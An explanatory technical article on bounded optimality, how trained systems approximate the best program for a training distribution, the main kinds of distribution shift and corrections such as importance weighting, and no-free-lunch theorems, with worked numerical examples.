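# Optimality for a training distribution, and what happens when deployment differs

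## What does it mean for a trained system to be optimal for its training distribution?

A computer program that chooses actions is boundedly optimal if no other program that the same machine can run would do better, on average, over a given collection of situations. AI researchers developed this standard in the 1980s and 1990s as a substitute for perfect rationality, which requires an agent to always take the action with the highest expected utility. No physical machine can do that outside trivial problems, because working out the best action takes time and the world changes in the meantime.

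Engineers train most of today's capable systems instead of writing them line by line. A learning algorithm adjusts a flexible program until it scores well on many examples. Perfect training would produce the best program the machine can run for the kinds of situation the examples come from. The *training distribution* is the probability distribution of those situations, and the *deployment distribution* is the probability distribution of the situations the system encounters in use. Any difference between the two is a *distribution shift*. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) cites medical studies in which many models for detecting diseases such as skin cancer and pneumonia failed to generalise, often because of such a shift.

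### Policy, loss, return and regret

A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action, or a set of probabilities over actions, to each situation a system can observe. An image classifier is a policy whose only action is to output a label. To train a classifier, engineers choose a *loss*, a number that measures how wrong one output is, and the learning algorithm lowers the average loss over the training examples.

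In reinforcement learning a system learns by trial and error. A reward function assigns a number to each step, and the *return* of an episode is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards usually counting for a little less. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, write the *expected return* of a policy π in an environment θ as

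V(π; θ) = E[ Σ_t γ^t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) ]

Here s_t and a_t are the state and action at step t, R is the reward, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Each θ is called a level, as in a video game, such as a maze with its walls in fixed places. Ordinary reinforcement learning tries to maximise the average of V(π; θ) over levels from the training distribution.

Procgen, a suite of games from OpenAI, generates each level from a numerical seed. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the usual protocol, in which researchers train a policy on 200 fixed levels and then test it on the full range. The training distribution is uniform over those 200 seeds, and the test distribution is uniform over all seeds. The *generalisation gap* is the average return in training minus the average return in testing. The gap is a poor measure by itself, because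 a policy that acts at random does equally badly in both and has a gap of about zero.

*Regret* is the shortfall of a policy's expected return from the best achievable in the same situation:

G(π; θ) = max_π′ V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

It corrects for difficulty, since a return of 0.3 is poor in a maze where 0.9 is possible but the best possible in a maze where 0.3 is the maximum.

### Russell and Subramanian's definitions

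*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) formally defines the best program that a given machine can run. It treats the machine M as a fixed interpreter. At each time step, M takes a program l, the program's current internal state and the latest observation, and produces a new internal state and an action. The action may be null if the program has not yet reached a decision. Two programs that compute the same answer at different speeds are therefore different agents, because they act at different times.

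An environment E consists of a set of states with a starting state, a function that gives the next state after each action, and a filter that determines what the agent observes. A utility function U assigns a number to each complete history of states. Running l on M in E produces one such history, and its utility is the value V(l, M, E). A designer usually has a whole set **E** of possible environments in mind, with a probability p(E) for each, so the value of a program over the set is a weighted average:

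V(l, M, **E**) = Σ p(E) V(l, M, E)

A bounded-optimal program l_opt makes this average as large as any program that M can run, and there may be several such programs. Perfect rationality maximises the same average over every conceivable mapping from observations to actions, whether or not a program on M could produce it. Russell and Subramanian illustrate the difference with chess on a personal computer with eight megabytes of memory. Such a machine can hold 2^(2^26) different programs. Very few of them play legal chess, and at least one has the best expected result under tournament conditions, which makes it bounded-optimal, though Russell and Subramanian do not identify it. No program on this machine can play as the perfectly rational player would, because a program that searched the game tree to the end would find the right move long after it had lost on time.

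The utility function defines the designer's problem, and Russell and Subramanian stress that an agent need not contain any representation of it. In classical decision theory an agent maximises expected utility according to its own beliefs, but in the 1995 definition the probabilities p(E) are given as part of the problem, and the program need not represent them either. An environment with p(E) = 0 contributes nothing to the sum, so a program can do anything there and still be bounded-optimal. If utilities lie between 0 and 1 and p(E) = 0.001, the worst possible behaviour in E lowers the average by at most 0.001.

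Researchers still refer to bounded optimality. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026), which concerns agents with a limited budget of computational work, cites it as one of the fields that study how an agent should choose its computations.

### From programs to trained networks

Russell and Subramanian wrote mostly about programs in general, but their symbols carry over to a neural network with little strain.

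| 1995 definition | Counterpart in a trained network |
|---|---|
| Machine M | The hardware plus the architecture, the fixed arrangement of layers that turns weights and an input into an output |
| Program l | One setting of the weights |
| Environment E | One training example, task or level |
| Probability p(E) | The training distribution |
| Utility U | The loss (with its sign reversed) or the reward, which the training code computes outside the network |
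| Value V(l, M, **E**) | Expected return, or expected loss with its sign reversed |
| l_opt | The weight setting with the best expected score on the training distribution |

The correspondence is weakest in the first two rows. A computer can run many programs that no parameter setting of a particular architecture can implement, so the best network with that architecture may perform worse than the best program for that computer. Fixing the architecture in advance is in effect choosing a more limited machine, because it rules out those other programs.

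Even with the architecture fixed, a trained network is bounded-optimal only at best. Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, review the mathematics of the shortfall. Their starting point is that the learning algorithm never has access to the expected loss over the whole distribution, which they call the population risk. It works with the empirical risk, the average loss over the n examples in hand. Three errors then separate the trained network from the best predictor of any kind:

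- Approximation error is the gap between that ideal predictor and the best weight setting the architecture allows.
- Statistical error is the largest difference, over all weight settings, between population risk and empirical risk.
- Optimization error is the gap, measured on the sample, between the weights the algorithm found and the best weights for that sample.

In expectation, the total excess loss is at most the approximation error plus the optimization error plus twice the statistical error.

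By the 1995 standard, the approximation error is not a failing, because it is the gap between perfect rationality and bounded optimality, which a limited machine cannot avoid. Training falls short of l_opt by at most the optimization error plus twice the statistical error. Neither error is easy to bound for real networks. Many of the analyses that Jiao and colleagues review assume that training finds the exact minimum on the sample, and those that follow the algorithm step by step need specially structured networks. When a network has more weights than there are training examples, useful bounds on the statistical error require some other restriction, such as a limit on the size of the weights.

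Researchers who reason about trained agents therefore tend to assume near-optimality. Abdel Sadek and colleagues model training as a process that may return any policy whose expected return is within a small threshold ε of the best, because training has finite optimization power. *General agents contain world models* (2025) uses a similar definition for agents that receive explicit goals. A bounded agent may fail more often than the optimal one, by at most a stated rate, and the bound applies only to goals up to a stated depth of sub-goals.

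### How close learning can come: Theorem 7

Russell and Subramanian also proved that a learning algorithm could come close to a bounded-optimal program for a deliberately simple machine. The machine runs decision procedures, called rules, each of which has a run time and a quality, the expected reward from acting on its recommendation. A program is a sequence of rules. The machine runs them in order, and when a deadline arrives it takes the action recommended by the highest-quality rule that has finished. Their running example is a mail sorter that must read the postcode on one letter before the next arrives. Its rules are neural networks of different sizes, and the larger networks read more accurately but take longer.

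First, a learning algorithm uses observed episodes to pick one rule for each possible run time and estimate that rule's quality. A scheduling algorithm then assembles the sequence with the highest estimated value. The rule-picking stage relies on a result from *Toward efficient agnostic learning* (Kearns, Schapire and Sellie, 1992). An agnostic learner makes almost no assumptions about the process that generates the right answers, and aims only to come close to the best rule in a fixed set.

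Suppose that each learned rule is within ε of the best rule with its run time, except with probability δ, and that each quality estimate is within ε_q of the truth, except with probability δ_q. Theorem 7 then bounds the shortfall of the assembled program l:

V(l_opt, M, **E**) − V(l, M, **E**) ≤ ε + 2ε_q

The bound holds with probability greater than 1 − m(δ + δ_q), where m is the number of rules in l_opt.

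Let s be the sequence obtained by replacing each rule in l_opt with the learned rule that has the same run time. The value of a sequence is a weighted average of the qualities of its rules, so s is at most ε worse than l_opt. The scheduler works from estimates, so it may choose another sequence l with a higher estimated value. The estimates can overstate the value of l by up to ε_q and understate the value of s by up to ε_q, so l is at most 2ε_q worse than s. Adding the two differences gives the bound. Since l may use any learned rule, the probability of failure should strictly count all of them and not just m, but this does not change the bound itself. The factor of two in the inequality for neural networks arises in the same way, from one error for the chosen candidate and one for the candidate it displaced.

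The number of episodes this takes grows polynomially in the complexity of the rules and in 1/ε, 1/δ and the corresponding terms for the estimates. This is a strong result by the standards of learning theory, and it holds however complicated the right answers are.

Every quantity in the theorem, though, refers to a single collection of environments. The algorithm estimates a rule's quality by averaging over sampled episodes, and that average predicts later performance only if later episodes come from the same source. This condition is needed even though the learner assumes nothing about the form of the right answer. The theorem also takes the deadline distribution as known; Russell and Subramanian left learning run times and deadlines for future work. They called the requirement of a stationary environment "too restrictive", since an agent that learns may alter later episodes.

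Most of learning theory assumes that the test distribution equals the training distribution. This is always so in the standard model of *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning, as *Learning Intersections of Halfspaces with Distribution Shift* (2024) points out. Without strong assumptions about the test distribution, polynomial-time learners have had no guarantees under a shift. The usual proofs need the two distributions to match, but a match may not be best for learning. *Limitations of Using Identical Distributions for Training and Testing When Learning Boolean Functions* (2025) shows that a class of functions can be learnable from one training distribution but not from one that matches the test distribution.

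### Three rules and a deadline

An example from Russell and Subramanian shows how much the optimal program depends on p. Each rule is a pair (quality, seconds): r1 = (0.2, 2), r2 = (0.5, 5) and r3 = (0.7, 7). The deadline is uniformly distributed between 0 and 10 seconds, and a program that hasn't finished any rule by then gets nothing.

Running r2 alone takes 5 seconds. The deadline comes later than that half the time, so the expected value is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The sequence r1r2 finishes r1 at 2 seconds and r2 at 7. The program scores 0.2 if the deadline falls between those times, which has probability 0.5. It scores 0.5 if the deadline falls after 7 seconds, which has probability 0.3. The expected value is therefore 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25. Running r3 alone gives 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. No sequence of the three rules beats 0.25, so r2 and r1r2 are both bounded-optimal.

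Now keep the machine, the rules and the utility function as they are, and change only the deadline. The same arithmetic gives:

| Program | Deadline 0–10 s | Deadline 0–4 s | Deadline 8–10 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| r1 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| r2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 |
| r3 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.70 |
| r1r2 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

With deadlines under 4 seconds, r2, which was optimal before, never finishes and is worth nothing. With deadlines between 8 and 10 seconds, every rule has time to finish, and r3, which was not optimal before, is the best program available. The programs have not changed, so whether a program is optimal depends on the distribution of deadlines as well as on the program.

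r2 and r1r2 happen to tie when the deadline is uniformly distributed. If the deadline falls between 2 and 5 seconds, r1r2 scores 0.2 higher, because it has produced a poor answer and r2 has produced none. If the deadline falls between 5 and 7 seconds, r2 scores 0.3 higher. These cases have probabilities 0.3 and 0.2, so each advantage contributes 0.06 to the expected score and the two cancel. Any shift that changes the ratio of those probabilities breaks the tie, and the training scores can't be used to predict which program will then score higher.

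Theorem 7 also allows programs that are nearly tied with the optimum. If ε = 0.02 and ε_q = 0.01, it permits a shortfall of 0.04, which is exactly the gap between the optimum and r3 alone. With errors that small the scheduler would not pick r3 from this list, but the inequality by itself does not exclude it. A learner that satisfied the bound could therefore end up with a program worth either 0.7 or 0.5 with late deadlines.

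Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that a policy's regret averaged over levels equals its shortfall on the average return, provided that the policy can observe which level it is in. The deadline programs don't meet this condition, because they cannot observe the deadline until it arrives. A program that knew each deadline in advance would run the best rule that fits, and would average 0.37 when deadlines are uniform between 0 and 10 seconds. Compared with that program, even the bounded-optimal programs have an average regret of 0.12, entirely because they don't know the deadline in advance.

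Russell and Subramanian found the same sensitivity in a simulated mail sorter with forty networks to choose from. One rule of thumb, picking the network with a 90% chance of finishing before the next letter, did badly when letters arrived an average of three seconds apart or less, but matched the best single network once the average interval passed four seconds. Picking the network with a 50% chance of finishing matched the best single network at average intervals of two seconds or less and did far worse than it beyond five seconds.

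Some ties are harder to detect than the one between r2 and r1r2, whose results differ from episode to episode. Russell and Subramanian introduce their value formula with the sequence r1r2r3, whose last rule would finish only at 14 seconds. With deadlines of at most 10 seconds, r1r2r3 earns exactly what r1r2 earns in every episode. If the deadline moves past 14 seconds, r1r2r3 earns 0.7 and r1r2 earns 0.5. A designer has a reason to include r3, because Russell and Subramanian prove that adding a better rule at the end of such a sequence never lowers its value. A learner gets no such reason from data drawn from the training distribution, so something other than the score has to decide between the two sequences, as it must when many different weight settings of a network fit the same data equally well.

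## How can deployment differ from training, and why does that hurt a limited system?

In the deadline example, r2 was one of the two best programs until the deadlines shortened, and then it had no value. Deployment can differ from training in other ways, and a remedy for one kind of difference may not help with another.

Suppose a system maps an input x to an answer y. Its training examples come from a joint distribution p(x, y), and the cases it encounters in deployment come from another, q(x, y). A joint distribution can be factored in two ways. The first, p(x) p(y | x), multiplies how often each input occurs by how likely each answer is for that input. The second, p(y) p(x | y), multiplies how often each answer occurs by how likely each input is for that answer. Researchers classify shifts, the differences between p and q, by which of these factors changes.

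### Four kinds of shift

| Kind | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | How often each input occurs | The right answer for each input | A classifier learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to label cartoons |
| Label shift | How often each answer occurs | The inputs that go with each answer | A disease becomes more common, but its symptoms do not change |
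| Concept shift | The right answer for a given input | Possibly the inputs | The usual name for a soft drink varies from one part of the United States to another |
| Missing support | Inputs appear that had probability zero in training | Possibly the right answers, though training gave no evidence about them | A face detector fails on close-ups, because its training set had no images that a single face filled |

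The examples come from *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*. Missing support is the extreme case of covariate shift, and the cartoons are arguably an example of it, since the training set contained only photographs.

The chapter also explains why no method can handle every shift. Suppose the pictures stay the same but the "cat" and "dog" labels are swapped. Without new labels, nobody could tell that anything had changed. Any guarantee therefore needs an assumption about how q relates to p.

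### Shifts in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning the situation at one step depends on earlier actions, so x and y are not enough to describe it. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, start from everything that happens in one step: the state s, the observation o, the action a, the next state s′ and the reward r. They write the joint distribution of the five as

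p(s) p(o | s) p(a | s, o) p(s′ | s, a) p(r | s, a, s′)

where p(s) counts as a separate source of shift only at the start of an episode. Each of the five factors can change while the others stay put. Wibowo and colleagues changed them one at a time in a game in which an agent crosses a 30 × 30 grid with ten obstacles to reach a target:

- For the initial state, the agent starts on the right side of the grid instead of at the bottom.
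- For the observation mechanism, the agent's view of its surroundings slips by one cell along both axes.
- For the transition dynamics, obstacles that used to stand still move one cell at every step.
- For the reward mechanism, hitting an obstacle costs 1 instead of 10, reaching the target earns 1 instead of 10, and each move costs 0.1 instead of 0.0001.
- For the policy implementation, the software rounds the numbers from which the agent picks its action.

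Rounding changes what Russell and Subramanian call the machine M, but leaves the environment and the learned parameters the same. Their definition gives no reason to expect the best program for one machine to be the best for another.

Wibowo and colleagues also separate what changes from when it changes. A component may differ between training and deployment, change while the agent is still learning, or both. They don't count every change in the data as a shift. Obstacles that move by a fixed rule produce different observations at every step, but a shift occurs only if the rule changes. They also don't count the new data an agent produces as its own policy improves, although other researchers do call that a distributional shift.

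Some shifts can't be detected from the observations alone. In one illustration, an agent begins 70% of its episodes on the left, and a camera reports its position correctly. Later, only 30% of episodes begin on the left, but the camera swaps the two sides. The image "left" appears at the start of 70% of episodes in both cases, so the change can be detected only when the agent moves and its movements appear mirrored.

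The size of the damage depends heavily on which component changes. Wibowo and colleagues reanalysed published results for a simulated runner trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The policy scored 5,751 without disturbance. Random noise in its observations reduced the score to 901, a loss of 84%, while noise of the same standard deviation in its actions reduced it to 3,790, a loss of 34%. (Equal standard deviations need not be equally severe disturbances.)

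Rankings of methods also change. In a set of simulated hand-manipulation tasks, PIE-G succeeded about 86% of the time under training conditions and SGQN about 89%. After the harder of two colour changes, PIE-G succeeded about 60% of the time and SGQN about 32%. After the harder change of camera view, PIE-G succeeded only 16% of the time and SGQN 51%, so someone who had tested only colour changes would have chosen the method that did worse when the camera view changed.

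### Why a limited predictor suffers when only the inputs change

Covariate shift sounds harmless. The right answers are the same as before, so a system that has learned them should go on giving them.

That reasoning is correct for a predictor that can produce any output at any input. If the loss is squared error, the best output at an input x is the average of y over all cases with that input, and this average does not depend on how often x occurs. Such a predictor, if it is optimal under p, is therefore also optimal under q, except where p(x) = 0, because training does not constrain its output there.

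Tian's course slides *Lecture 3* (2024) prove the same for models that output probabilities. If some parameter setting θ* reproduces the true probabilities p(y | x) exactly, then at every input the expected loss of any other setting equals that of θ* plus a Kullback–Leibler divergence. This divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ and is never negative, so θ* has the lowest expected loss however the inputs are distributed. Tian credits the first analysis to Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000). If no setting reproduces the true probabilities, the best setting generally depends on which inputs are common.

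For example, let y = x², let x be uniform on [0, 1], and let the predictor be a line ax + b. The slope that minimizes mean squared error is the covariance of x and x² divided by the variance of x, which is (1/12) / (1/12) = 1. The best line passes through the averages of x and y, 1/2 and 1/3, so b = −1/6. The mean squared error of x − 1/6 is the variance of x² minus the variance the line accounts for, 4/45 − 1/12 = 1/180.

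Now let the inputs in use be uniform on [1, 2]. The error of the same line is

∫₁² (x² − x + 1/6)² dx = 241/180

or about 1.34, which is 241 times as large. The new inputs are no harder for straight lines in general, because the best line on [1, 2], which is 3x − 13/6, again has an error of 1/180.

This example combines the restriction to lines with a lack of data. Training had no inputs above 1, so even an unrestricted predictor would have had no data there. To isolate the effect of the restriction, suppose 1% of the training inputs come from [1, 2] and 99% from [0, 1]. With enough data, an unrestricted predictor now learns x² on both intervals. The best line for this mixture is about 1.12x − 0.22. Its error is 0.007 on [0, 1] but still 1.05 on [1, 2], because errors on [1, 2] get only 1% of the weight in training.

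A restriction hurts only if it excludes the right rule. For example, a predictor limited to parabolas would recover x² from training data on [0, 1] alone and be exactly right on [1, 2].

Modern networks have far more parameters than a line, but covariate shift can still hurt them. If a network is flexible enough to represent the right rule, Tian's proof applies, and with unlimited data and perfect optimization the shift does not matter wherever the training distribution has mass. With a finite sample, the network has few examples to learn from in regions where p(x) is small. The approximation, statistical and optimization errors that Jiao and colleagues analyse are all averages over the training distribution, so their total can be small even when the error on rare inputs is large, and a shift can make those inputs common.

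### Importance weighting and where it breaks

If training puts too little weight on the inputs that matter, an obvious remedy is to change the weights. Assume that p(y | x) is the same in training and deployment. The expected loss of a predictor f in deployment is then

E_q[ℓ(f(x), y)] = ∬ ℓ(f(x), y) q(x) p(y | x) dx dy

Multiplying and dividing by p(x) turns this into an average over the training distribution:

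E_q[ℓ(f(x), y)] = ∬ ℓ(f(x), y) [q(x) / p(x)] p(x) p(y | x) dx dy = E_p[w(x) ℓ(f(x), y)], with w(x) = q(x) / p(x)

So a learner can minimise the deployment loss using only training examples by multiplying each example's loss by the *importance weight* w(x). Shimodaira proposed this weighting for the log-likelihood. In terms of bounded optimality, the weighting replaces the training distribution in the objective with the deployment distribution, so the best program under the new objective is also the best for deployment.

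Suppose the line learner is trained on the 99-to-1 mixture, but the inputs in deployment are spread evenly over [0, 2]. To match deployment, examples from [0, 1] get a weight of 0.5/0.99, about 0.505, and examples from [1, 2] get a weight of 0.5/0.01 = 50. The best weighted line is 2x − 2/3. Its error over [0, 2] is 4/45, about 0.09, against 0.53 for the unweighted line. But its error on [0, 1] is also 4/45, which is 16 times the error of the line fitted to that interval alone. Weighting lowers the error on [1, 2] but raises it on [0, 1], because the learner can still fit only a line.

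In a sample of 1,000 such examples, about ten come from [1, 2] and carry half of the total weight. If a few of them are unusual or mislabelled, they shift the whole fit. The more the two distributions differ, the fewer examples the fit depends on. In the original example, with no training inputs above 1, the ratio q(x)/p(x) is infinite on [1, 2], and there are no examples there to reweight.

Dive into Deep Learning describes a startup that was developing a blood test for a disease that mainly affects older men. The startup had blood samples from patients and collected healthy controls from university students. A classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormone levels or alcohol consumption. The training set had no blood from healthy older men, which the test would need to handle in use. According to the book, conventional corrections were unlikely to help.

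Weighting also requires an estimate of q. Estimating the two densities separately and dividing them tends to work badly because density estimation is hard, according to *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection*. A common alternative is to train a classifier to tell unlabelled deployment inputs from training inputs, then use the odds it assigns to "deployment" as the weight. Engineers often cap the weights, which makes the result more stable but only partly corrects the shift.

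Label shift can be corrected similarly, with weights q(y)/p(y). To estimate q(y), the true frequency of each answer in deployment, the engineer measures how often the classifier confuses each pair of answers on held-out training data, records how often it gives each answer in deployment, and solves a system of linear equations. This works only if the classifier is reasonably accurate and deployment contains no new categories. For an abrupt concept shift, the textbook offers little beyond collecting new labels and retraining.

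### A bound on the error after a shift

Importance weighting needs the right answers to stay the same. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, dropped that assumption and asked how bad the deployment error of a classifier can be. Their result covers yes-or-no classification with a fixed set H of available classifiers. Apart from a sampling term that shrinks as the number of unlabelled inputs grows, it states that every h in H satisfies

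ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

S stands for the source, which is training, and T for the target, which is deployment. The three terms on the right mean different things:

- ε_S(h) is the classifier's error on the training distribution. Ordinary training lowers this term and no other.
- d(S, T) measures how far apart the inputs are, as far as H can detect. Take any two classifiers in H and compare how often they disagree in training with how often they disagree in deployment. The largest difference over all pairs, doubled, is d.
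- λ is the joint error of the best hypothesis, the lowest sum of training error and deployment error that any single classifier in H achieves.

The proof compares h with that best joint classifier, h*. In deployment, the error of h is at most the error of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree. That rate is at most ½ d higher than in training, where h and h* disagree at most as often as h errs plus as often as h* errs. Adding these up gives the bound, where λ is the sum of h*'s errors in training and deployment.

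Engineers can estimate d from unlabelled inputs, again by training a classifier to tell training inputs from deployment inputs. They can't estimate λ without labels from deployment, so they have to assume it is small. If it is large, no classifier in H does well on both distributions, and Ben-David and colleagues conclude that training only on data from the training distribution can't be expected to produce a classifier that does well in deployment.

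The system's limits affect the bound through λ. *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) notes that λ is zero when the right answers have not changed and the true rule belongs to H. The theorem does not cover regression, but the straight-line example is a close analogue. Any single line's errors on [0, 1] and [1, 2] add up to at least 8/45, while x² has zero error on both. Restricting H can raise λ, but it also leaves fewer pairs of classifiers that can disagree, so d is smaller or unchanged.

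With missing support, the bound usually becomes useless. Suppose H contains every rule of the form "yes if x is at least t", and the inputs move from [0, 1] to [1, 2]. The rules with t = 1 and t = 2 practically never disagree in training and always disagree in deployment, so ½ d = 1. The bound is then at least 1, which tells us nothing because an error rate can never exceed 1.

Researchers still use distances of this type to anticipate failures. *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) studied detectors of AI-written text that were trained on one language model's output and then had to recognise another's. It measured how often a classifier confused the two models' texts, and this rate correlated with the detector's performance on the second model (r = 0.755).

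### Measured drops and the accuracy line

The bound allows accuracy to fall a lot but does not imply that it will. Around 2019 to 2021, researchers began to measure such falls systematically. Some rebuilt the test sets of well-known benchmarks, following the original procedure as closely as they could. The best-known example is ImageNet-V2, a new test set for the ImageNet image collection. Small differences in how the images were gathered still changed accuracies substantially. WILDS is a collection of ten datasets with real shifts, such as satellite images from later years. According to *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), WILDS showed that large gaps persist on natural shifts even for methods that do well on artificial ones.

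Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models and plotted each one's accuracy on the training distribution against its accuracy after a shift. On a scale that stretches the regions near 0% and 100%, the points fell close to a straight line. For 219 ImageNet models tested on ImageNet-V2, the line accounted for 99.6% of the variation between models (R² = 0.996). For the satellite images in WILDS, R² was 0.984. Changing the model type, the amount of training data or the length of training moved a model along the line but hardly off it. Models that were more accurate on the training distribution were also more accurate after the shift, but a gap between the two accuracies remained.

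This was encouraging for people who train on average loss. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine algorithms on seven image datasets and found that careful average-loss training matched the best methods designed for shifts. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) extended the pattern to the rate at which pairs of models agree with each other, which researchers can measure in deployment without labels.

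Miller and colleagues also found exceptions. One is Camelyon17, a WILDS dataset of tissue samples, in which models must detect tumours in slides from a hospital that was not in the training data. Hospitals stain and photograph tissue differently. Among models with 95% accuracy on the training hospitals, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than chance, to 95%.

Later work has mostly examined why the line appears. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022), where ID and OOD stand for in- and out-of-distribution, cites one explanation, that many benchmarks contain only mild shifts, in which each example is about as likely after the shift as before. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that noisy labels together with irrelevant input features can make the correlation negative.

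A spurious correlation is a regularity that helps on the training data and fails elsewhere, such as a background that usually accompanies one kind of animal. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) derived the conditions under which a shift exposes a model's reliance on spurious correlations, and proved that the accuracy line disappears under those conditions. They found that most of the leading datasets still show the line, which they take to mean that those benchmarks don't test for the problem many researchers use them to study.

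*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces OODSelect, a method that searches standard test sets for groups of examples on which models with higher training-distribution accuracy do worse. Some of these groups made up more than half of the test set. Because the search is designed to find bad cases, the existence of such groups alone would prove little, but their size and semantic coherence are harder to dismiss. MIT LIDS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine learning metrics* reports that, for chest X-rays, some of the best models at one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of the patients at another, even though their average performance across all patients looked fine.

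Language models also lose accuracy under small changes to their prompts. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) tested ten changes to the prompts of five tasks. Rephrasing the templates of a task about identifying the right name in a sentence lowered accuracy from 98% to 71%, adding typing errors to a question about prices lowered it from 96% to 80%, and lengthening the prompts of another task lowered it from 97% to 96%. Each baseline is the task's usual prompt, not the model's training text, so these figures measure sensitivity to wording more directly than the effect of moving away from the training data.

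Methods that forecast accuracy after a shift struggle in the same cases. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compared such methods and found that they fail when the shift changes the mix of groups within the data and those groups carry a strong spurious correlation. In a separate test that grouped PACS, an image collection, by category, with no strong spurious correlation, the five methods tested ranked models well, with average rank correlations between 0.64 and 0.79.

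## What can be guaranteed when the deployment environment is unknown?

Every correction for distribution shift described so far needs some knowledge of deployment, such as a sample of its inputs or an assurance that the right answer for each input has stayed the same. Without any such knowledge, past performance guarantees nothing about new cases. Mathematicians and computer scientists made this old worry about induction precise in the 1990s, in results called *no-free-lunch theorems*.

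### The no-free-lunch theorems

David Wolpert proved the best-known no-free-lunch theorem for supervised learning (learning from labelled examples) in 1996. According to the summary in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023), every learner has an average accuracy of 50% on inputs it has not seen when all possible yes-or-no problems are weighted equally.

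An example with three inputs, a, b and c, shows why. Each input has the label 0 or 1, so there are eight possible labelings. The learner sees the labels of a and b and has to predict the label of c. If a is 1 and b is 0, exactly two labelings fit, one with c = 0 and one with c = 1, so any prediction is right in one and wrong in the other. The same is true for the other three pairs of labels for a and b, so the learner is right in four of the eight labelings. Randomising doesn't help, because a learner that answers 1 with probability 0.7 is right with probability 0.7 when c = 1 and 0.3 when c = 0, which again averages to one half.

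More data doesn't help either. With twenty yes-or-no features there are 1,048,576 possible inputs, and a learner that has seen all but one of them still averages 50% accuracy on the last one.

Wolpert and William Macready published a counterpart for optimization in 1997. It concerns procedures that search for the highest value of an unknown function on a finite set by evaluating one point at a time. Averaged over all possible functions, any two such procedures that never evaluate the same point twice do equally well, because the values already found carry no information about the rest.

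Another version, which Goldblum and colleagues take from a 2014 textbook by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, does not average over problems. For every learner, there is some task on which it will probably do badly but another learner would do perfectly.

### The objection to the uniform average

Giving equal weight to every labeling is the same as tossing a fair coin for the label of each input, so the labels seen in training give no information about the labels of other inputs. Wolpert's conclusion follows almost at once from this assumption. The usual objection is that nothing people want to predict fits it.

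Goldblum and colleagues make the objection precise with *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program in a fixed programming language that outputs a given string. A string of a thousand ones has a very short program, but a record of a thousand coin tosses almost never does, because there are far fewer short programs than strings. The probability that a random string of n bits has a program at least k bits shorter than the string is at most 2^(1−k). For k = 20, this bound is one in 524,288.

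They use this fact to prove a no-free-lunch theorem of their own. Take n examples with random labels from C classes. With probability at least 1 − α, every classifier f satisfies

CE(f) ≥ ln C − (ln 2 / n) · (K(f) + 2 log₂ K(f) + log₂(1/α) + c)

CE is the cross-entropy, a common loss for probabilistic classifiers, and ln C is its value when the classifier gives every class the same probability. K(f) is the classifier's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it, and c is a constant that depends on the programming language. A classifier can do much better than guessing on random labels only if that program is long enough to store a good part of them. With two classes, a million labels and a 1,000-bit classifier, the loss can fall at most about 0.0007 below 0.693, if c is small.

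A classifier that beats guessing can compress the labels it predicts. Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels of several tables of data and two image collections, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and the labels compressed far too well to have come from coin tosses. Goldblum and colleagues also rearranged tables, on subjects such as airline delays, into images and trained networks designed for photographs on them. The tables had no spatial structure for these networks to exploit, yet the networks still learned well enough for the theory to guarantee much of their accuracy.

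The problems people care about share a great deal of structure, so one learner with a preference for simple rules, which neural networks seem to have, can do well on many of them. This is a good reply to the argument that no-free-lunch theorems rule out general-purpose learning.

### Why a regular world is not enough

The reply gives much less help after a distribution shift. Goldblum and colleagues themselves distinguish a problem that a learner cannot learn from an unusual input on which a trained model fails. The guarantee they get from simplicity concerns only the first. With probability at least 1 − α, every rule h satisfies

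R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √[ (K(h) ln 2 + ln(1/α)) / 2n ]

where R̂(h) is the error on the n training examples, R(h) is the expected error on new ones, and K(h) is here a slightly different version of Kolmogorov complexity. For a rule of 10,000 bits, a million examples and 99% confidence, the last term is about 0.06. Like Theorem 7, however, the bound covers only new examples from the training distribution.

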